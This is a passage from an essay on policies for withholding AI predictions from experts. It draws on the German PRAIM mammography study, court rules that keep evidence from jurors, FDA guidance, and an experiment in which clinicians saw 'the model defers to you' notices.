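*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists remained in charge of every scan. In the German programme, two radiologists read each woman's scans independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist, and the group decides whether to recall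 her for further tests.

The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, gives each examination a score from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). Two thresholds then determine what the radiologist sees.

| Score | Intended share of examinations | What the radiologist sees |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | A "normal" tag in the list of scans to read |
| Middle | 38.5% | Nothing |
| High | 1.5% | Nothing at first, then an alert marking the suspicious area if the radiologist reads the scan as normal |

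The rule depends on the AI's confidence and, for the alert, on the radiologist's verdict. It contains no fitted model of reliance, so two radiologists who read the same scan as normal get the same display, however likely each is to accept an alert. It therefore isn't steering in the sense used here, although its designers did consider how people generally react, and had radiologists read first without the alert to limit automation bias. Eisemann and colleagues also acknowledge that the "normal" tag may exploit automation bias, since radiologists may be less willing to recall a woman whose scan carries it.

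Radiologists lose little information under this policy. They learned how the tags and alerts work before using the software, so they can infer that the software did not rate an untagged scan as clearly normal. If they then read the scan as normal and no alert appears, they know the score was below the upper threshold. The software hides only where a score lies within the middle range.

The AI group consisted of 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the software. The alert appeared in 2,233 of these examinations, and radiologists changed their reading in 1,077 of them. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses that the researchers say screening would otherwise have missed. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in scans that the software had tagged as normal.

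| Per 1,000 women screened | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Invasive cancers, adjusted | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ, adjusted | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The adjusted detection rate was 17.6% higher with the software (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjustment matters because the radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination. They could see the "normal" tag before choosing, and some read the tagged scans in Vara's viewer, then switched to their old viewer for the rest, partly because it had better tools for suspicious cases. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either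 group, given the radiologists involved and the AI's label. A check with a placebo in place of the software found almost no effect, as it should have. Even so, the finding that the software didn't raise recalls depends on the adjustment.

A higher detection rate doesn't necessarily benefit the women screened. Much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never have become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance. It would take two or three years of follow-up to learn whether earlier detection prevented later cancers and whether radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts. Some authors were affiliated with Vara.

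PRAIM is consistent with the radiologist experiment in one respect, because its software gives advice only where it is confident, and the harm in the experiment occurred where the AI was uncertain. But no group in PRAIM saw every score, so the study can't show that withholding scores in the middle range was better than showing them.

### Objections to withholding findings from experts

One objection to a policy based only on the AI's prediction is that radiologists know things the AI doesn't, and the policy can't account for when that knowledge would change how they use the prediction. For example, a radiologist who has read that the patient has no cough may be the one who should see that the AI gives a cloudy area a 40% chance. The objection is right in theory. Someone who combined the radiologist's knowledge and the AI's prediction perfectly would be more accurate than 86% of the radiologists,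 while the AI alone is more accurate than 78%. But the radiologists didn't combine them well even when they had the clinical history, and the history made no significant difference to the effect of the AI's predictions. The objection is a good reason to keep radiologists involved, but it doesn't show that they also need the prediction.

A second objection is that a doctor who signs a diagnosis has a professional duty to weigh the evidence about the patient, and can't do this if a hospital has hidden some of it. The reply is that the duty exists for the patient's sake, and a doctor doesn't fulfill it by weighing a prediction in a way that makes the diagnosis worse. Medicine already withholds opinions for this reason. The two German radiologists read each scan independently so that neither simply follows the other. But that practice is open, and if either of them is suspicious, the conference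 brings their findings together. If a policy never reveals the AI's prediction, the doctor can't compare it with their own findings, yet is still answerable for the decision. A later section covers the liability of doctors who overrule AI.

Average results may also misrepresent individual radiologists. In the radiologist experiment, 48% of participants did better with the AI, so a policy based on the average would withhold useful information from many of them. Fitting a model to each radiologist could address this, but it takes many repeated readings, and Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of their data which found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts who will benefit. They cite another study in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more from the AI, so a short test of this ability might help. Patients seldom choose their radiologist,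 so before one is assigned, the policy that works best on average is also the best bet for each patient. Once the radiologist is known, it will still be the wrong policy for some patients.

Finally, doctors who don't see the AI's predictions can't learn when to trust them. Noti and Chen's participants, however, learned more from selective advice than from constant advice, which is some evidence against this. Seeing predictions without finding out who was right may not teach much anyway. About 60% of the radiologists had used AI tools before the experiment, and the group as a whole still made both mistakes. A hospital could show the withheld prediction after the doctor has signed the report, together with any later biopsy result. The doctor could then learn from the prediction without it affecting the decision, but would need a way to reopen the case if there was a serious discrepancy.

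### Is it paternalism if the patient is the one protected?

A hospital that hides a prediction from a radiologist does so to protect the patient, not the radiologist. The usual objection to paternalism is that competent adults are entitled to make their own mistakes, but that doesn't entitle radiologists to make mistakes about their patients. The policy resembles the rule that two doctors must read every screening mammogram, which protects women by limiting each doctor's authority.

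Hiding the prediction still fits the idea of epistemic paternalism quite well, whoever benefits. Epistemic paternalism, which the next section discusses in the courts, means controlling what people learn, without consulting them, so that they reach truer beliefs. Radiologists can reasonably complain that someone else is managing their judgement without asking them. A hospital can answer much of this complaint by explaining the policy and its evidence, and by giving radiologists a say in it.

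Withholding a prediction may be more paternalistic toward patients than toward doctors. The prediction is about the patient's body, and the hospital keeps it from the doctor acting on the patient's behalf, for the patient's own good and usually without asking the patient. Many patients would probably agree if they knew that the policy made their diagnosis more accurate. Others might want any suspicion considered, even if that meant more false alarms. In PRAIM, the sites told women that they used AI, and the ethics committee waived the need for informed consent.

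None of this applies if the real purpose is to save money. In the calculation above, if the value placed on a missed diagnosis is low enough, the policy removes the radiologist from nearly every case, mainly to save the $10. A hospital that says it withholds AI findings to protect patients should therefore be able to state the value it placed on a missed diagnosis and show that patients do better.

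### Alternatives to withholding

Giving advice after a first reading records the doctor's unaided opinion and lets the software focus on disagreements, as PRAIM's alert does. It doesn't by itself correct the two errors in using the advice. One group in the radiologist experiment worked in this order, and its answers were among those the researchers used to estimate both errors. PRAIM's alerts may work better because they are rare and appear only when the AI is confident. About 9% of the alerts that radiologists saw led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 0.6% of all examinations.

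Letting doctors request advice respects their authority more than any policy that chooses for them. The experiment suggests that they would often ask when advice is useful, because predictions helped radiologists who were unsure. But this policy would not help a doctor who is confident and wrong, because few people ask for help with a question they think they have answered. Those 204 cancers came from scans that a radiologist had just read as normal. Doctors may also ask for reasons unrelated to accuracy. PRAIM's radiologists could choose when to use the software, and some used it for the scans that were quickest to read. In the email and photograph studies described earlier, letting people choose when to ask worked no better than letting the software choose, and sometimes worked worse.

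Better training would remove the reason for withholding AI findings, and according to Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists would then see them in many more cases. Their participants had already received written instructions, a video, figures on the AI's performance and 50 worked examples, and had to pass a comprehension test. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. They were taught how well the AI performed, but not that a prediction based on the same X-ray partly repeats what they have already seen. Nobody knows yet whether practice with feedback would stop radiologists from treating the prediction as independent evidence.

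Hospitals could also have radiologists report a probability without seeing the AI's, then use software to combine the two with a formula. This avoids both errors and uses everything the radiologist knows. However, radiologists might exaggerate their probabilities to get the result they want, and they would no longer make the final judgement.

Of these options, having radiologists read first and then showing them rare, high-confidence alerts has the best evidence from real screening. A hospital could add advice on request for cases in the middle range without taking anything away from doctors, and then compare the results with those from PRAIM, which showed no AI advice for such cases.

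### What American guidance requires

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains when software that advises health professionals is exempt under a 2016 law. One of the four conditions is that the software must enable professionals to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. Another is that the software must not analyse medical images. Software that reads X-rays or mammograms is therefore a device even if radiologists can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

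The review condition matters for software that works from other records, such as a program that suggests treatments based on a diagnosis and laboratory results. FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the test results, along with relevant facts about the patient and any missing or unexpected data. To avoid overloading the reader, it suggests putting the information most relevant to the decision first, with further detail available. The guidance isn't binding, and companies may meet the condition in other ways. Software that fails the condition comes under device regulation, but it isn't illegal.

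The condition concerns recommendations "that such software presents", so it doesn't clearly cover one that software calculates but withholds. A company could argue that there is nothing to review when the software shows nothing. But the FDA counts failing to act because no prompt appeared as an error caused by automation bias, so it has reason to ask how a system decides when to show nothing. Choosing reasons for their persuasiveness would be harder to defend, because a doctor reviewing them wouldn't see the real basis for the recommendation.

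Software for urgent decisions can't meet the review condition, because professionals are unlikely to have time for a review. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the revised guidance moved this restriction from another condition without clarifying which decisions count as time-critical.

Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the agency has since published a discussion paper on generative AI, which sets no new requirements. In 2026 the FDA also gave two tools that draft chest X-ray reports a designation meant to speed up their development and review, but the designation does not permit their sale. If radiologists open such a draft before they look at the image, they will see the AI's complete reading before forming their own, whereas PRAIM's alerts work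 in the reverse order.

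## Court rules that keep evidence from jurors

American trial judges hide relevant facts from jurors who they expect would use them badly, much as a hospital might hide an AI prediction from a radiologist. But judges do this under published rules and in front of lawyers who can object. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this is justified, and psychologists have tested whether telling jurors to ignore a fact works as an alternative.

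### Weighing a fact against its effect on jurors

In American federal courts, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, and jurors normally hear all relevant evidence. Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the judge exclude it if dangers such as unfair prejudice, misleading the jury or wasting time substantially outweigh its probative value, which is how much it helps to prove something. Because of the word "substantially", jurors still hear the evidence if its value and its danger are about equal.

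In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that prejudice is unfair when it tempts jurors to convict for a reason other than proof of the crime charged. Harm to the defendant is not enough to make evidence unfair, since all good evidence of guilt hurts the defendant.

Johnny Lynn Old Chief was arrested in 1993 after a fight in which someone fired at least one shot. Prosecutors charged him with assault with a dangerous weapon, using a firearm in a violent crime, and possessing a firearm as a convicted felon. For the last charge, the jury had to find that he had an earlier conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. He had been convicted of an assault that caused serious bodily injury. He offered to admit to having a qualifying conviction if the jury didn't learn what it was for. The prosecutor refused, and the judge let him show the jury the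 court record, which listed the crime, the victim and the five-year sentence. The jury convicted Old Chief on every count.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision five to four. It agreed that the record was relevant, but held that a judge must compare evidence with the alternatives to it. The jury needed to know only that Old Chief's conviction was of the kind that bars a person from having a gun, and his admission proved that just as well. The record added only the name of a crime much like the ones he was on trial for, which could lead jurors to think that a man who had committed one assault had probably committed another. The ruling is narrow, because prosecutors can usually choose their own evidence even if the defendant concedes the point it would prove. A past conviction is different because it establishes a person's legal status and isn't part of the story of the crime.

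Instead of excluding evidence, judges can admit it and tell jurors how they may use it. Under the official notes to the rule, reproduced in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013), judges should consider whether such an instruction would work. The dissenting justices in Old Chief's case thought it would. But the judge at his trial told jurors to use the conviction only to decide whether to believe Old Chief as a witness, although he hadn't testified. Jurors who obeyed would have had to acquit him of the gun charge, because they couldn't have used the conviction to find that he was a felon.

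### Banning a whole kind of evidence

For some evidence, the rules fix the result of the weighing in advance. Rule 404(b) bars evidence of other crimes or bad acts when it is offered to show that someone has a bad character and acted accordingly. Such evidence can be relevant, but in a 1948 opinion that the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in 1997, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that it is said "to weigh too much with the jury". A past crime can still be admitted to prove something else, such as a motive. In 1994 Congress made exceptions for sexual assault and child molestation trials.

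A different test applies when a defendant testifies and prosecutors want to use old convictions to suggest that the defendant is lying. A committee of judges, lawyers and academics that advises on the evidence rules wants to make that test stricter, according to its chair (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

| Rule | Evidence | When jurors hear it |
|---|---|---|
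| 403 | Relevant evidence in general | Unless its danger substantially outweighs its value |
| 609, current | A testifying defendant's past serious crime that didn't involve dishonesty | Only if its value outweighs its prejudicial effect |
| 609, proposed | The same | Only if its value substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect |
| 404(b) | Other bad acts, to show that someone acted in character | Never for that purpose, with a few exceptions |

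The committee proposed the change because many judges had misapplied the current test and admitted convictions for crimes similar to the one charged. Appeals rarely correct this, because a defendant can appeal such a ruling only after testifying. In May 2026 the committee voted 7–2 to recommend final approval. The committee's reasoning is a problem for the argument that evidence should be excluded because judges can be trusted to predict how jurors will react.

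### Goldman's argument

The philosopher Alvin Goldman named epistemic paternalism in a 1991 article, *Epistemic Paternalism: Communication Control in Law and Society*. *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* (2025) quotes the norm he began with, which seems hard to dispute. When one person is making up their mind about a question and another controls the evidence, the second should, "from a purely epistemic point of view", supply all the relevant evidence they can at negligible cost. Courts break this norm whenever they exclude relevant evidence to protect jurors from error.

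Goldman answered that the norm is wrong because what matters is whether people end up believing the truth, and evidence helps only if they weigh it roughly correctly. If rule makers can foresee that jurors will give a fact far too much weight, jurors may get closer to the truth without it. Withholding the fact is paternalistic because nobody asks the jurors whether they want the protection.

For Goldman, whether an exclusion is justified depends on how reliable the person in control is, what standard that person uses, what the audience is like, and whether the audience can get the information elsewhere. Croce's *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority* describes the original idea as a more reliable party protecting a less reliable one, and argues that the protector needn't be an expert. A trial judge fits that description well, because the judge knows no more than the jurors about whether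 Old Chief fired a gun but may know more about how people react to criminal records.

Keeping evidence from jurors can make their beliefs more accurate, but that is only part of what the rules do. Suppose a juror is supposed to convict only if she is at least 90% sure of guilt. The other evidence makes her 70% sure, and weighing the defendant's criminal record correctly would make her 75% sure. She might overreact to the record, become 92% sure and convict. Hiding it would leave her 5 percentage points from the correct figure instead of 17. But she might also weigh the record correctly, reach 75%, and decide that this is enough to convict a man with his past. Hiding the record then makes her belief slightly less accurate, but the court hides it anyway to stop her from lowering the standard of proof.

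The Supreme Court considered both dangers in Old Chief's case. Goldman's argument applies only to the juror who overreacts. Keeping evidence from the other juror overrides her aims instead of correcting her beliefs, so it needs a separate defence.

### Defenders and critics

Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended the practice in *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013). He argues that people who reason badly also tend to be overconfident, so they won't correct themselves or volunteer for help, and someone else has to impose the correction. His first condition is that the reasons for wanting people to have truer beliefs mustn't conflict with other reasons, such as moral ones. His second is that there must be good evidence that everyone subject to the interference is likely to end up with better beliefs. It would be hard to meet the second condition with an advice policy based on average reactions,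 since nearly half the radiologists did better with the AI's predictions.

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, is the most famous critic of rules that exclude evidence. "Exclude evidence, you exclude justice," he wrote in *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827). He argued that courts should hear all relevant evidence unless hearing it would cause too much expense, delay or trouble, and should warn decision-makers about weak kinds of evidence instead of excluding them. Scholars now call this approach free proof.

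Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, revived this position in *Truth, Error, and Criminal Law* (2006). To apply Rule 403, a judge has to know how much weight a fact deserves and how much jurors will give it. Laudan saw little reason to believe that judges can estimate jurors' mistakes. He and the legal scholar Ronald Allen later argued that jurors often guess that a defendant who doesn't testify has a criminal record, so hiding the record may not protect the defendant much. But in data on more than 300 criminal trials, Theodore Eisenberg and Valerie Hans found that juries that learned of a criminal record were more likely to convict mainly when the other evidence was weak, which is when a wrongful conviction is most likely.

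Guessing is also a problem for exclusion in general. In *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, Hrishikesh Joshi objects that each piece of evidence affects how people interpret the rest, so hiding one piece can distort their reasoning about something else. He thinks people rarely know enough about someone else's beliefs to justify hiding evidence from them. Under Old Chief's proposal, jurors would have heard that he was a felon without hearing why, and some might have imagined something worse than assault. *Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics* (2001) describes the exclusion rules as a way to "blindfold" jurors. The researchers recorded real civil juries deliberating in Arizona and heard jurors discuss whether the parties had insurance, a subject the rules try to keep out of their decisions.

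Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, asks why truer beliefs would justify interfering with someone. If they matter because they make that person's life go better, epistemic paternalism is ordinary paternalism and has to meet the usual objections. If they matter for their own sake, it's hard to see why that would be enough to override someone's own inquiry. This dilemma largely doesn't apply to jurors or radiologists, because their accuracy benefits someone else, the defendant or the patient. It does apply to software that hides information from people making decisions about their own health or money.

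### Can jurors ignore what they have heard?

Courts exclude some evidence largely because jurors have trouble setting it aside when told to. In *On the Inefficacy of Limiting Instructions* (1985), Roselle Wissler and Michael Saks gave mock jurors a case in which the defendant had a criminal record, and told them to use the record only to judge whether he was truthful. The jurors convicted most often when the past crime was the same as the one charged, yet their ratings of his truthfulness hardly changed. They had apparently treated the record as evidence of his guilt rather than of his truthfulness.

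Nancy Steblay and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies, with 8,474 participants, in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*. Evidence that jurors were supposed to ignore still moved their verdicts toward the side it favored. Instructions worked better when judges explained why the evidence was inadmissible.

Jurors seem more willing to disregard evidence when the judge explains that it might be wrong than when it seems true and is barred for some other reason. In an experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers (1997), mock jurors learned that police had recorded the defendant confessing on a wiretap. When the judge ruled the tape out because it was barely audible, jurors largely ignored it. When he ruled it out because the police had obtained it illegally, it still influenced them.

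Most of these studies used written summaries or recordings of trials, and many had no group deliberation, so real juries may do better. Judges may also have trouble disregarding inadmissible evidence. For *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski (2005) gave hypothetical cases to sitting judges. The judges were influenced by some facts they knew they had to disregard, including a plaintiff's criminal record, but managed to disregard a confession obtained in violation of the right to a lawyer. In a jury trial, the judge can exclude evidence before the jurors see it, whereas a judge who decides alone has already seen the evidence they exclude.

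### Keeping case details from forensic examiners

Forensic examiners, who compare fingerprints or DNA for a living, are a closer parallel to the radiologists than jurors, who are lay people and serve once. In 2006 Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to be a match years earlier. They told the examiners that it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Four of the five no longer called it a match. The sample was tiny, but the experiment compared each examiner's new judgement with their own earlier judgement of the same prints.

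One remedy is linear sequential unmasking, which Dror and colleagues set out in 2015. The examiner analyses the mark from the crime scene and records what it shows before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner can revise the analysis later but must record any changes, so anyone can see whether the suspect's print changed the reading of the mark. Details irrelevant to the comparison, such as whether the suspect confessed, can stay hidden throughout.

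There is a case for hiding a confession from a fingerprint examiner even if the examiner would weigh it correctly. A confession may be excellent evidence of guilt, and an examiner who took it into account might match prints more accurately. But the jury will hear the confession too, and if it has already influenced the fingerprint finding, the jury will count it twice, much as the radiologists counted the same shadow on an X-ray twice. Hiding the confession keeps the finding independent, so the jury can combine the two. PRAIM's alerts also come after a first reading, but the person who sees the alert makes the final decision too.

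### Showing the score with a warning

Wisconsin took the opposite approach to risk scores at sentencing. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two lesser charges after a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. His sentencing report included scores that rated him high risk from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because COMPAS's maker treated its formula as a trade secret, so he couldn't challenge its accuracy.

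In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It let judges see the scores but not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must also carry written warnings that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised questions about whether it rates minority offenders as riskier than it should.

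The court relied on warnings where Rule 403 might have excluded the evidence. A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* objected that the warnings don't indicate how serious the problems are, and that judges aren't equipped to work this out. The studies of mock jurors and of judges support this objection, as does the earlier finding that warning people about an overconfident AI didn't improve their decisions. A later section covers how risk scores change judges' decisions.

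A score can also do harm that a court applying the limits in *Loomis* can't detect. A judge can list independent reasons for a sentence that the score made longer, perhaps without knowing that it did.

### The proposed rule on AI evidence

Federal courts have no specific rule for evidence that an AI system produced. If an expert witness relies on AI, Rule 702 requires the judge to check that the expert's methods are reliable. But the rule doesn't clearly apply if a party offers the output through someone who merely operated the software. Furman explains that flaws may be hidden in the program, which nobody can cross-examine. The advisory committee therefore proposed Rule 707, which would hold such output to the Rule 702 standard.

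The proposal has stalled. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the rule for comment, with the Justice Department opposed, and the comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. The American Association for Justice warned that the rule could catch routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Other commenters thought it too narrow, because it applies only when a party admits that AI produced the evidence. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department argued in its comment letter that existing rules already covered the problem.

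In May 2026 the committee decided not to move forward and rewrote the draft. The new version normally requires the party offering the evidence to give the other side reasonable notice and to have an expert explain how the AI reliably produced it. The rule would take more than three years to come into force even if all went well, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) describes a meeting on 15 October 2026 at which invited experts struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

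Judges would assess the reliability of the software's output under Rule 707, but under Rule 403 they also consider how jurors will use it. They could therefore exclude reliable output because jurors would treat it as infallible. Neither rule would have helped Loomis, even in a federal court, because the evidence rules don't apply at sentencing.

Ontario is considering stricter rules for civil cases. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) says that parties would have to disclose which AI system they used, how it was trained and what the prompts were. Under a version put to lawyers in 2025, if the authenticity of AI evidence were challenged, the party offering it would have to show that its probative value exceeds its prejudicial effect. Evidence whose value and prejudicial effect were about equal would be excluded, whereas Rule 403 would admit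 it.

### How an AI advice policy differs

| | Rule 403 | Sequential unmasking | *Loomis* warnings | AI advice policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A judge, after hearing both sides | The laboratory | The state's highest court | Whoever sets the objective, usually the developer or the buyer |
| Is the rule public? | Yes | Yes, if the laboratory publishes its procedures | Yes | Seldom |
| Can someone affected contest it? | Yes, at trial and on appeal | Yes, by questioning the examiner in court | Partly, since the formula is secret | Usually not |
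| Does a record survive? | Yes | Yes, of the first finding and later changes | Yes, of the score but not of how it was calculated | Only if the software keeps one |
| Does it depend on a forecast about this decision-maker? | Not usually; judges consider jurors in general | No | No | Yes, if it uses a personal reliance model |

The other protections depend on the record. When a judge excludes evidence, the lawyer who offered it must normally tell the court, out of the jury's hearing, what it would have shown, so that an appeal court can decide whether the ruling was wrong. The jurors don't know what they missed, but the judge and both sides do, and one side has a strong reason to object. When advice software withholds a prediction, there may be nobody in the room who knows that the prediction exists, and a patient can't appeal against the withholding without learning of it.

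The courts have nothing like a personal reliance model. If a judge gave each juror a personality test, then read Old Chief's record only to the nine of twelve who would probably weigh it properly, the jury as a whole might reach a better verdict. But the lawyers would be arguing to people who had heard different evidence, and the jurors couldn't discuss all of it together. Rule 403 avoids this by treating all jurors alike, though it hides facts from some who would have used them well. A personal reliance model can avoid hiding those facts, but its predictions are about individuals, who have little chance to dispute them.

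## Disclosure and consent: clinicians told that the AI has held back

Advice software could easily tell users whenever it withholds a prediction, which would answer the complaint that they don't know what they are missing. But users then have to work out what the notice means. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied how 259 American clinicians responded to such notices. Clinicians who saw them missed more needed treatments than clinicians working without AI.

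### An experiment with 259 clinicians

Selective prediction hides a model's predictions where they are likely to do harm and leaves the person to decide alone. Researchers who simulate its benefits usually assume that people then decide as they would without AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption.

Each clinician judged nine cases based on real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, a serious breathing problem. The three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them or none. The clinicians read the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray, rated how likely each cause was, and chose treatments. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the right diagnosis.

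The first three cases came without AI. In the other six, a model scored each cause from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores.

The model made 135 predictions about the 45 patients in the study and was right 75% of the time. The researchers used the right answers to choose 28 predictions to hide, only 10% of which were right. A real system wouldn't have those answers, so the experiment shows how people respond when the software chooses almost perfectly what to withhold. The researchers didn't base their choice on a forecast of any particular clinician's reaction, so it doesn't count as steering under the earlier test.

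The table gives the results for those 28 predictions, from the paper's 2026 revision.

| | No AI | Every prediction shown | Notice instead of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients treated who didn't need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients not treated who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Conditions diagnosed in patients without them | 28% | 44% | 21% |
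| Conditions missed in patients with them | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Seeing the wrong predictions lowered clinicians' treatment accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding them recovered 5 of those points. The remaining gap could be due to chance. Withholding brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level, but clinicians who saw the notice missed as many needed treatments as those who saw the wrong predictions. The rise in missed treatments, from 31% to 42%, was statistically significant, but the rise in missed diagnoses was not.

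Withholding still led to more correct decisions overall. On the other 107 predictions, which both groups saw, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% for clinicians who saw every prediction and 83% for those who saw some notices. Weighting the two sets of predictions by size gives about 73% correct decisions without AI, 75% with everything shown and 77% with selective prediction. A hospital that counted only correct decisions would choose selective prediction, and would not notice the extra patients who went without antibiotics or other treatment unless it looked at each type of error separately.

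The rise in missed treatments depends on a comparison with three cases that always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the change. The study also had no group in which the software hid predictions without telling clinicians, so it can't show whether the notice caused the problem or whether an unexplained blank would have been worse.

### What the clinicians may have read into the notice

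Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the notice to mean that the condition was absent. They would then diagnose it less often whether or not patients had it, and the diagnosis figures fit that pattern. The treatment figures fit it only partly, because unnecessary treatment didn't fall below its original level. For a patient who has the condition, a wrong score is one that calls it unlikely. Clinicians missed treatments about as often after the notice as after seeing mostly wrong scores, so for these patients the notice had much the same effect as a low score.

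The clinicians had been warned against this reading. Before they saw any notices, they had to answer a multiple-choice question about what a deferral meant, and they couldn't continue until they chose the answer that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". They may have forgotten this or never fully taken it in, or they may have understood it and still let the notice influence them.

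Another explanation is that a condition with a score beside it comes to mind more easily than one without. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure may not think hard about pneumonia. Both explanations predict fewer diagnoses of the hidden condition, so the results can't distinguish between them. Jabbour and colleagues mention an earlier study by Elizabeth Bondi and others, in which people looked for animals in wildlife photographs and the software showed either its whole answer or nothing. Withholding the answer reduced the harm from wrong predictions, so the problem may be showing some scores while hiding others. But spotting animals differs from treating patients in many other ways. A better test would hide all three scores for some patients, so that no visible score could draw attention away from the hidden ones.

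Clinicians may also have taken the notice as a sign of a difficult case and hesitated to treat. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the difficulty of these cases at 1.17 on average without AI, 1.20 with every prediction shown and 1.27 with selective prediction. The increase is consistent with this, but it seems too small to explain much.

Experience with similar tools may help. Missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in practice, but only from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. The experienced group was older and included more men and more physicians. Being a physician doesn't seem to explain the difference, since missed treatments rose by 11 points among physicians and 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The study was too small to compare such groups reliably.

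People can also read too little into silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a game in which senders could reveal or withhold information. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so receivers should have treated silence as bad news, as the theory described earlier predicts. Many weren't sceptical enough unless they received repeated feedback. The clinicians seem to have made the opposite mistake, treating a message that was meant to be neutral as evidence against a diagnosis. The players' improvement with feedback is another reason for hospitals to show doctors the hidden predictions afterwards.

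### Whether influence survives disclosure

A nudge influences people's choices by changing how the options are presented, without banning anything or offering money. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that nudges such as defaults "typically work best in the dark". If he was right, a hospital that told doctors how its software influences them would lose some of the benefit.

*Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested this with a hypothetical form on which people state what treatment they would want near the end of their lives. The form had default answers for five treatments, such as a feeding tube, which favoured prolonging life for some participants and comfort for others. Some learned about the defaults before filling in the form and some only afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with no defaults.

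| Share choosing comfort, averaged over the five treatments | Comfort was the default | Prolonging life was the default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told about the default | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| Told beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Told afterwards, then chose again without a default | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

Disclosure shrank the effect by about two fifths. The participants were mostly well-educated people making hypothetical choices, and defaults may affect other people more.

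Other experiments have mostly found that disclosure does not make nudges less effective. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018), in *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, set a default contribution to reducing carbon emissions and told some participants that it might influence them, what it was for, or both. None of these messages significantly changed the default's effect. *‘Fear of the Light’?*, a review by Bruns, Fillon and colleagues of 19 publications with 20,988 participants, found that disclosure, if anything, made nudges very slightly more effective, by an average of 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.08). But results varied widely between studies, 103 of the 114 comparisons involved defaults, and only two studies took place outside a laboratory or an online survey.

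*Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that these disclosures informed people. In several experiments, about half of the participants or fewer could answer a simple question about the nudge after reading the disclosure. In another pair of studies, about a third of people noticed a preselected option without help, and almost 60% noticed it when a message pointed it out. Nudges may therefore keep working after disclosure partly because many people don't take in the message. Disclosure does sometimes weaken a nudge. In one study, the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50% when they knew about the default.

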